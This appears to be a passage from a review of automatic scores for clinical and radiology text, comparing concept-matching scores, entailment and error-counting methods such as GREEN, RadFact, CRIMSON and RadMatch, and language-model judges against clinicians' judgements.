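General notes need more statuses than present, absent and uncertain. The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition for programs that extract information from clinical notes, used six statuses for medical problems. The examples below all contain the concept "chest pain".

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | The patient has chest pain |
| Absent | The patient denies chest pain |
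| Possible | This may be cardiac chest pain |
| Conditional | Chest pain when climbing stairs |
| Hypothetical | Come back if chest pain develops |
| Associated with someone else | His father had chest pain |

A score without assertion status treats all six statements alike. The CheXpert labeller's three statuses correspond to the first three rows. The labeller marks a mention as present when none of its rules match, so one built the same way for general notes would probably count the last three rows as the patient's current problems.

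Hypothetical statements are hard to avoid in some documents. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists six topics that a doctor should cover when a patient leaves hospital. One is the symptoms that should bring the patient back, all of which are hypothetical.

Adams and colleagues warn that confusing a patient's condition with a relative's, or not identifying which treatments the patient tolerated and which the doctors stopped, could lead to serious treatment errors. The version of NegEx that Joshi and colleagues cite can also identify whose condition a note describes and when it occurred, but their score uses it only to detect negation.

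The i2b2 statuses apply to medical problems, so they do not record whether a doctor started, stopped or merely considered a drug. They also leave out dates and doses. A tenfold error in the dose of metformin, for example, would not change the concept. Ben Abacha and colleagues give the example of a note that says "Back pain stopped 8 days ago" when the correct statement is "Low back pain started 8 years ago". Concept matching would detect at most the change from low back pain to back pain, the least important of the three errors.

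### The price of an open list

A larger dictionary is useful only if the program can find its concepts in the text. Irvin and colleagues decided against two general-purpose extractors for the CheXpert labeller: MetaMap, which links phrases to the UMLS, and DNorm, which identifies diseases. Both produced what they called "weak extractions" on the Stanford reports.

Later tests suggest that this was a sensible decision. Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, compared extractors on eleven collections of medical text. An extraction counted as correct if it overlapped the phrase a human annotator had marked and had the same identifier. DNorm's F1 was 0.60 on research abstracts of the kind its developers designed it for, but 0.18 on hospital discharge notes.

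| Extractor | Discharge notes, ShAReCLEF | Discharge notes, MIMIC-IV-EL | Average of eleven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickUMLS | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UMCR | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

UMCR, Lamarche and Zouag's own system, uses a language model that is given the annotation guidelines and searches the dictionary for the best concept. It does better than QuickUMLS on both sets of discharge notes, though an F1 of 0.35 is still low. Some errors may come from differences over what counts as a concept, since the MIMIC-IV-EL guidelines gave little detail.

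In *MedJEx*, Kwon, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested two extractors, QuickUMLS and MedCAT, on a different task, finding terms that a patient might not understand. Six experts had marked these terms in 18,178 sentences from hospital notes. On the test sentences, QuickUMLS found 62% of the marked terms and MedCAT found 32%. Both often missed abbreviations such as "s/p" (status post, meaning after a procedure) and numerical terms such as "20/40", the result of an eye test.

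Only 22% of the terms that QuickUMLS extracted were on the experts' list, but this low precision is a poor measure of QuickUMLS's quality because the experts had deliberately left out medical words that most people know, such as "heart" and "pain". The 62% is also not quite the recall for medical concepts, since the list included words such as "tender" and "intact".

A concept that the extractor misses in both notes has no effect on the score, but one it misses in only one note lowers the score. For example, if the reference spells out a term and the candidate abbreviates it, the extractor may find only one of them, and the candidate loses credit for a correct statement. Suppose an extractor finds each concept with a probability of 0.62, independently in the two notes. If the notes had exactly the same content, it would find about 38% of the concepts (0.62 × 0.62) in both, and their concept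 F1 would be about 0.62. In practice the misses are not independent, because notes on the same patient share much of their wording. The score therefore depends partly on how closely the candidate's wording matches the reference's, which concept matching was supposed to avoid.

Incomplete references add to the problem. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research in which 33% to 63% of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results and 2% to 40% lacked discharge medications. A candidate summary that correctly includes this missing information loses precision, just as a candidate chest X-ray report does when it mentions an enlarged heart that the radiologist left out.

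### Agreement with human judgements

Ben Abacha and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing 21 automatic scores on seven collections of machine-written summaries. For three of the collections, annotators with medical backgrounds listed the facts in each summary and its reference and counted how many were correct, incorrect, invented or omitted. For the other four, annotators marked wrong or missing phrases in sections of clinical notes.

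The team then calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the human counts. This correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. On the same scale, the annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.67.

In the table, *factual F1* combines the share of the candidate's facts that are correct with the share of the reference's facts that the candidate includes. A good score correlates highly with factual F1 and strongly negatively with the rate of invented facts.

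| Score | Factual F1, short visit summaries (400) | Factual F1, radiology impressions (182) | Factual F1, longer clinical notes (54) | Invented facts, average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.31 | -0.02 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.79 | -0.20 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.78 | -0.19 |
| MIST, ROUGE-1 recall and BERTScore combined | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 | -0.15 |
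| MedBARTScore | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.51 | -0.38 |

MIST did best on radiology impressions, the texts with the smallest range of facts. On the longer notes, where an open list of concepts should be most useful, it did much worse than ROUGE-1 recall, which is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the candidate. There are only 54 of these notes, but the gap is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.05 to 0.53 for MIST and 0.66 to 0.87 for ROUGE-1 recall.

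The comparison is not entirely fair to MIST, because the reference notes in this collection began as drafts by summarisation programs. Doctors' staff or other experts may have left those drafts largely unchanged, and Ben Abacha and colleagues point out that this makes word overlap more likely. On the short visit summaries, MIST still trailed ROUGE-1 recall by 0.08.

MIST's correlation with invented facts was close to zero, as expected from a formula that never penalises an extra concept. MedBARTScore did best on this measure. It uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given the other, and gives medical words twice the weight of other words. The extra weight made little difference. Plain BARTScore, which lacks it, had an average correlation of -0.37 with invented facts, and its average correlation with factual F1 was slightly higher than MedBARTScore's (0.31 against 0.29).

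The average correlation with factual F1 was 0.66 when MIST was combined with two other scores, compared with 0.65 for BERTScore recall alone. Medical concepts therefore added almost nothing to BERTScore, a general measure of similarity.

These results do not establish how well MEDCON works, because it was not among the 21 scores. MEDCON is an F1 score, so it penalises extra concepts and may detect invented facts better than MIST. But it gives no credit for related concepts, and a false statement about a concept already in the reference lowers neither MEDCON nor MIST. The doctors' preferences that Joshi and colleagues collected are more direct evidence on concept F1, but they cover only four systems.

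### From main score to supporting score

Concept scores have also helped produce training data. *Medically Aware GPT-3 as a Data Generator for Medical Dialogue Summarization* (Chintagunta, Katariya and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write several summaries of each exchange between a doctor and a patient, then kept the one that mentioned the largest share of the medical concepts in the exchange. Doctors preferred these summaries to ones GPT-3 wrote in a single attempt.

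The team used 210 doctors' summaries as examples for GPT-3 and generated enough data to train a summariser that performed about as well as one trained on 6,400 doctors' summaries. The selection rule ignores negation, so it could not distinguish "has a headache" from "has no headache". The team evaluated the trained summarisers with concept F1 and negation F1, which partly checked for this weakness.

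By 2025, researchers were using concept scores alongside language-model judges. Yao and colleagues had 18 language models write discharge summaries and scored them with ROUGE, BLEURT, a concept score called UMLS-F1, and a judge that rated eight qualities, including factual accuracy and fit to the patient. They also asked two clinicians to compare pairs of simulated discharge conversations. The judge agreed with the clinicians in 80% of cases, but the study did not compare UMLS-F1 with the clinicians' choices, so it doesn't show how well that score matches their judgement.

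Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) collected 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks*, including the one by Yim and colleagues. For open-ended tasks, they used language-model judges, usually two per task, instead of older methods such as ROUGE and BERTScore. They argue that word overlap fails on abbreviations and synonyms, the problem that the UMLS was supposed to solve, and that similarity scores lack a modern language model's knowledge of the world.

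## Extracting findings without any list

A program can extract the findings directly from the two texts, without a list of labels or a medical dictionary. RadGraph did this in 2021 with a trained tagger, and most later scores use language models. The best of them agree with radiologists much more closely than label scores do, but they take far longer to run and their results depend on which language model is used.

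### RadGraph

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had radiologists mark every term in 500 Boston reports that named a body part or an observation. Any word could qualify, so the vocabulary is open, but each term had to have one of four types: anatomy, observation present, observation uncertain or observation absent. The radiologists then drew three kinds of link between terms:

- *Located at* joins an observation to a body part.
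- *Modify* joins a describing word to the term it describes.
- *Suggestive of* joins an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.

In "old right rib fractures", RadGraph marks "fractures" as an observation located at "rib", with "old" modifying "fractures" and "right" modifying "rib". Almost none of this matches "acute fracture of the left clavicle", the invented injury that did not change the 14 labels. RadGraph's weakness is that it keeps the report's own words, so "cardiomegaly" does not match "enlarged heart".

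A neural network trained on the marked reports found terms with an F1 of 0.94 on Boston reports and 0.91 on Stanford reports. Its F1 for links was 0.82 on the Boston reports and 0.73 on the Stanford reports. Two radiologists agreed on links at 0.95 for the Boston reports but only 0.75 for the Stanford reports, partly because a phrase such as "right greater than left pleural effusions" has no single correct markup. Uncertainty was the hardest status for the network, as it was for the CheXpert labeller. The network's F1 for uncertain observations in the Boston reports was 0.70, compared with 0.95 for a radiologist.

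### One pair of reports

Corbière and colleagues present two short CT reports that show how the newer scores differ. The doctor ordered the scan to rule out pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung.

| Reference report | Candidate report |
|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | – |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema |
| Moderate pleural effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left pleural effusions |
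| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly |
| Stable thoracic spondylosis (wear in the spine) | Worsening thoracic spondylosis |
| – | Pneumonia in the right middle lobe |

On the 14 labels, the candidate has two true positives (effusion and cardiomegaly), one false positive (pneumonia) and one false negative (edema), so its F1 is 0.67. The missing answer to the doctor's question does not affect the score, because embolism is not one of the 14 labels.

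### GREEN and RadFact

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to list the errors in a candidate report. It sorts them into the six categories that radiologists used for ReXVal, marks each as significant or insignificant, and explains it in a sentence. The training data came from GPT-4, which had analysed 100,000 pairs of reports. Some of the candidates were machine-written, and others were altered copies of the reference or reports on other patients. The score is

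GREEN = *M* / (*M* + *E*),

where *M* is the number of matching findings and *E* the number of significant errors. If *M* is 0, the score is 0 however many errors there are. In the CT example, a judge might count two matches (effusions and cardiomegaly) and three significant errors (edema, pneumonia and the missing statement on embolism), which gives 2/5, or 0.40. If it considered the missing statement insignificant, the score would be 0.50.

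*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadFact, which has no error categories and is based on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A language model decides whether the reference report entails each statement in the candidate report. The share of entailed statements is the *logical precision*. The *logical recall* is the share of statements in the reference that the candidate entails.

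"Small left pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion", but the reverse does not hold. A vague candidate can therefore have perfect precision and be penalised only in recall.

In the CT example, a strict judge would pass two of the candidate's six statements, the cardiomegaly and the left effusion, giving a precision of 0.33. It would pass one of the reference's five statements, the cardiomegaly, giving a recall of 0.20. RadFact gives the spondylosis the same weight as the edema. When Bannur and colleagues applied RadFact to their own system, MAIRA-2, the Boston reference reports entailed 52.9% of the system's sentences.

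### Severity weights in CRIMSON

CRIMSON, by Baharoon and colleagues, uses GPT-5.2 to extract the abnormal findings from both reports and weight each one. The model also takes into account the patient's age and the reason for the examination.

| Significance | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate effusion, consolidation |
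| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

A finding of weight *w* that appears in both reports earns a credit of *w*² / (*w* + *e*). Here *e* is 0.5 for each significant error in a detail such as side, size or certainty, and 0 if there is none. If *C* is the total credit, *F* the total weight of invented findings and *W* the total weight of the reference's findings, then

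score = (*C* - *F*) / *W*.

When *F* is larger than *C*, the score is -*A* / (1 + *A*), where *A* = *F* - *C*, so it always stays above -1. A candidate that calls an abnormal chest normal scores 0. The developers chose this zero point because a radiologist could start from a normal template and add the abnormal findings. A negative score therefore suggests that correcting the draft would take more work than starting from the template.

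Suppose the judge rates the edema in the CT example as urgent, the effusions as actionable, the cardiomegaly as not actionable and the spondylosis as benign. Then *W* = 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The candidate gets credit for the effusions and the cardiomegaly, so *C* = 0.75. It also falsely reports a pneumonia, and if that counts as actionable, *F* = 0.5. The score is 0.25/1.75, or 0.14.

Small changes in judgement change the score considerably. If the judge considers the error in the size of the right-sided effusion significant, the credit for the effusions drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the score falls to 0. If the judge accepts the size but rates the pneumonia as urgent, the score is -0.20.

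The fixed penalty for a wrong detail can also be proportionally smaller when the error is more dangerous. An effusion reported on the wrong side loses half its credit, while a tension pneumothorax reported on the wrong side loses only a third, even though a doctor who believed the report might put a drain into the healthy side. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit because a roughly correct finding still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem.

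On ReXVal, weighting the errors improved agreement with radiologists. Across the four sets of candidates, CRIMSON's plain error count had a tau of 0.72 to 0.74 with the number of significant errors, and its weighted count had a tau of 0.77 to 0.80. The final score, which also includes credit for correct findings, had a lower tau of 0.61 to 0.71.

### RadMatch step by step

Corbière and colleagues split the comparison into three stages and store the result of each, so a reader can trace every counted error to specific statements.

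1. *Extraction.* A language model breaks each report into single findings, including normal ones. It records details such as status, side, size and change over time, and rates each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine. The rating of a normal finding depends on the question it answers. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical here because the doctor ordered the scan to find out.
2. *Matching.* The model groups findings that concern the same abnormality, even if the reports disagree about it. "Moderate pulmonary edema" therefore matches "no pulmonary edema", and their conflict counts as one error instead of an omission plus an invention. The candidate's two effusions match the reference's single statement about both sides. The embolism and the pneumonia remain unmatched. A program checks that the model has accounted for every finding, and repeats the step if it has not.
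3. *Grading.* Fixed rules compare the status and side of matched findings. The rules and the model share the work on measurements and changes over time, and the model grades the other details. An error takes the highest rating of the findings involved, so denying the edema is an urgent error.

The candidate's three significant errors are the missing statement on embolism, the denied edema and the invented pneumonia. The change from stable to worsening spondylosis is also an error, but it is routine and is not included in the main count. The smaller right effusion does not count as an error.

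### Normal findings

The scores differ most in how they treat normal findings. The table shows how the missing statement on embolism affects each score. All values except RadMatch's are hand calculations, and a real judge could decide some findings differently.

| Score | Value for the CT example | Effect of the missing "no pulmonary embolism" |
|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 0.67 | None |
| GREEN | 0.40 | Lowers the score if the judge considers it significant |
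| RadFact | Precision 0.33, recall 0.20 | Lowers recall, like any other missing statement |
| CRIMSON | 0.14 | None |
| RadMatch | 3 significant errors | Adds one critical error |

Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they list, and a system should not gain or lose by matching one person's habits. RadMatch reduces the same problem by ignoring routine normal statements that a system omits and extra normal statements that the reference does not contradict. It still counts denials that answer the doctor's question, because ruling something out is often the reason for the examination.

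### Agreement with radiologists

The table, with data from Corbière and colleagues, gives Kendall's tau between each score and radiologists' error counts. The ReXVal column uses all errors, and the others use only significant errors. SRR-BERT is the label score with 55 categories.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
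| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Single prompt | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The largest improvement is on RadEvalExpert. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means RadMatch orders about 76 of every 100 pairs of reports as the radiologists do. Part of its lead comes from identifying which patients' reports contain more errors. When the team compared only candidates for the same patient, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

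RadMatch's lead over GREEN on ReXVal is less impressive than it looks, because it compares RadMatch's error count with GREEN's score between 0 and 1. Ostmeier and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the number of errors GREEN lists correlates with the radiologists' total at a tau of 0.79.

For MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues took 100 CT reports, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three candidate reports for each, with zero to seven deliberate errors. Two radiologists read each of the 300 candidates without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They logged 1,582 errors, including many harmless invented findings, and marked only 29% as significant, although the plan called for every inserted error to be significant.

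The two radiologists often disagreed about which errors mattered, so RadMatch's 0.45 on this set does not mean it is better than a radiologist. On total errors, where they agreed more, RadMatch reached 0.53, below their 0.69.

### A single prompt does about as well

The "Single prompt" row in the table comes from asking the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, how many clinically significant errors the candidate contains. The single prompt scores close to RadMatch on all four collections and does better on total errors in body CT, with a tau of 0.66 against 0.53.

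The single prompt is worse at separating significant errors from the rest. On body CT, it counted 2.40 errors per candidate, close to the radiologists' total of 2.64 but about three times the 0.77 they considered significant. RadMatch counted 1.15. On RadEvalExpert, however, the single prompt's count of 3.43 was closer than RadMatch's 2.18 to the radiologists' 3.94 significant errors.

The stages therefore do little to improve the ranking of reports. Their main benefit is a record that people can check, which has already exposed faults that a short label list would miss. For example, Merlin, a CT report-writing system, generated reports of a removed uterus for 86% of the abdominal scans whose reference report described a prostate.

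Two chest CT systems, CT-CHAT and RadFM, scored slightly above an always-normal baseline on CRG, the score over 18 labels, but did worse than a fixed normal template on RadMatch. On CT-RATE, Corbière and colleagues found 2.24 significant errors per report for CT-CHAT and 2.79 for RadFM, compared with 2.11 for the template. CRG encourages a system to mention findings it is unsure of, while RadMatch counts an invented finding as one error, the same as a missed one.

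### Disputes over significance

Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions across 60 examinations. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the counted errors were errors. But they kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings, lowering 21 to insignificant and deciding that the other 4 were not errors. They kept the smallest share on abdominal CT, 43 of 61. The radiologists saw each decision before judging it, which probably made them more likely to accept it.

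Lu and colleagues found that general-purpose models also tend to overrate errors. They used the ReEvalMed pairs, on which CheXbert did no better than chance.

| Judge | Significant errors recognised | Harmless variations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one step | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, two steps | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one step | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two steps | 98.0% | 51.0% |
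| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |

In the two-step version, the model first listed the differences and then rated each one separately. This made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of harmless variations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant. Newer models may be better at telling which differences are harmless, but a developer cannot assume that splitting the task will help.

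### Other scans and other ways of scoring

Bologna and colleagues tested judges on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine imaging methods and 22 parts of the body, and on the X-ray findings sections of RadEvalExpert. Experts had rated the RaTE-Eval reports from 0 to 5 instead of counting errors. For the team's own score, VERT, a language model lists errors, as in GREEN, but gives the overall rating directly instead of calculating it from a formula. The table shows tau with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

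| Score | RadEvalExpert findings (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.371 | 0.447 |
| GREEN's formula | 0.332 | 0.420 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.561 | 0.197 |
| RadFact | 0.295 | 0.312 |
| CRIMSON | 0.264 | 0.218 |

A score that counts errors is the best predictor of radiologists' own error counts but the worst predictor of their ratings. A developer therefore has to decide which of the two to predict before choosing a score.

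GREEN does better than CRIMSON here, but CRIMSON did better on RadEvalExpert and body CT in the comparison by Corbière and colleagues. The choice of model may explain much of the difference. Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's instructions on general-purpose models, while the RadMatch comparison used GREEN's own small model, which its developers had trained mainly for chest X-rays. CRIMSON's instructions are also specific to chest X-rays, which would put it at a disadvantage on RaTE-Eval.

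VERT's agreement with experts varied by type of scan, from 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels to 0.56 for ordinary CT. Every judge had trouble counting errors. Most reported too many when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more. When the team deleted several findings from a report, the judges missed some of the omissions, though they detected most invented findings. More computation did not reliably improve agreement. With GREEN's instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort.

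### Cost and choice of judge

The table shows the estimated time each score would take for 190,460 report pairs. CheXbert labelled that many single reports in about 18 minutes. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

| Score | Seconds per pair | Time for 190,460 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert, labelling both reports | 0.011 | 36 minutes |
| GREEN, four pairs at a time | 1.06 | 56 hours |
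| RadMatch, chest X-ray, one pair at a time | 7 to 13 | 16 to 28 days |
| RadMatch, chest X-ray, 32 pairs in parallel | 0.58 | 31 hours |
| RadMatch, body CT, 32 pairs in parallel | 4.0 | 9 days |

The GREEN figure is for one data-centre graphics card, and the RadMatch figures are for two consumer cards. At these speeds, RadMatch can score a test set of 3,000 chest X-ray reports in about half an hour. Using it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which needs far more scores, would be much harder.

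RadMatch also needs a capable enough language model as its judge. Corbière and colleagues tested it with eight models, and with seven of them tau was between 0.40 and 0.48 for significant errors in body CT. With the eighth, MedGemma 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, tau was only 0.17. This model often failed to match findings in the required format, so RadMatch counted an average of 11 errors per report, compared with two or three with the other judges. Once a model was good enough, a stronger one made little difference, and GPT-6 Astra did no better overall than open models that run on a hospital's own computers.

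Judges that rank reports equally well can give different totals. On ReXVal, GPT-4.1 found 1.62 errors per report and Claude Opus 5.5 found 1.41, though their tau values were almost the same. A published RadMatch score is therefore comparable only with others from the same judge. Repeated runs can also differ. Over four runs, RadMatch gave the same count every time for 99.5% of ReXVal candidates but only 76% of body CT candidates. Over five runs, CRIMSON's score stayed the same for 62% of ReXVal candidates and 19% of body CT candidates.

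### Checking clinical notes against the record

Researchers can check a discharge summary or visit note against the patient's record instead of against one written by a doctor. A correct detail that the doctor left out then doesn't count as an error, but a mistake already in the record can pass the check. VeriFact (2025) checks individual facts this way, and MedFactEval (2025) uses a jury of language models.

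Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, point out that such tools produce scores without a principled way to decide which scores should worry a clinician. Their system checks whole sentences using a language model, GPT-5-mini, which rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE flags a sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold. For example, three "supported" ratings, one "partly supported" and one "unsupported" give an average of 0.7.

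The team chose the threshold from documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had already labelled the errors. They aimed to leave an unsupported sentence unflagged in at most 15% of summaries. If *n* is the number of labelled documents and *R* the share in which a given threshold misses such a sentence, they took the lowest threshold for which

(*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15.

With 350 documents, this allows misses in at most 51. To find omissions, the model rates each sentence in the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it. CARE then highlights the sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

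| Summary | Unsupported sentences caught | Share of summary flagged | Omissions caught | Share of record highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visit | 87.5% | 13.7% | 88.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital course | 85.7% | 13.5% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Discharge summary | 94.9% | 22.6% | 90.9% | 65.7% |

CARE works well for unsupported statements, because a clinician has to reread only a small part of the summary. It is much less practical for omissions in long records. For discharge summaries, it highlighted an average of 236 sentences, about two-thirds of the record.

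These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5's labels, so the team also asked two clinicians to label 46 documents. CARE flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians identified. For omissions, GPT-5's labels matched the clinicians' almost as well as the clinicians' labels matched each other. The F1 was 0.80 versus 0.85 for hospital courses and 0.66 versus 0.72 for visit notes. Agreement on individual unsupported sentences was lower, even between the clinicians.

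In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, and took no longer. Coverage reached 79.0% when the omissions that CARE highlighted were also counted.

Checking whole sentences is less precise than checking single claims. If one sentence in a summary states that a patient has diabetes, has chest pain and takes metformin, and only the chest pain is wrong, all three claims share one rating. But because the judge reads the sentence in context, it can in principle detect errors that MEDCON and the other concept scores miss, such as attributing the mother's disease to the patient or listing a discontinued drug as current.
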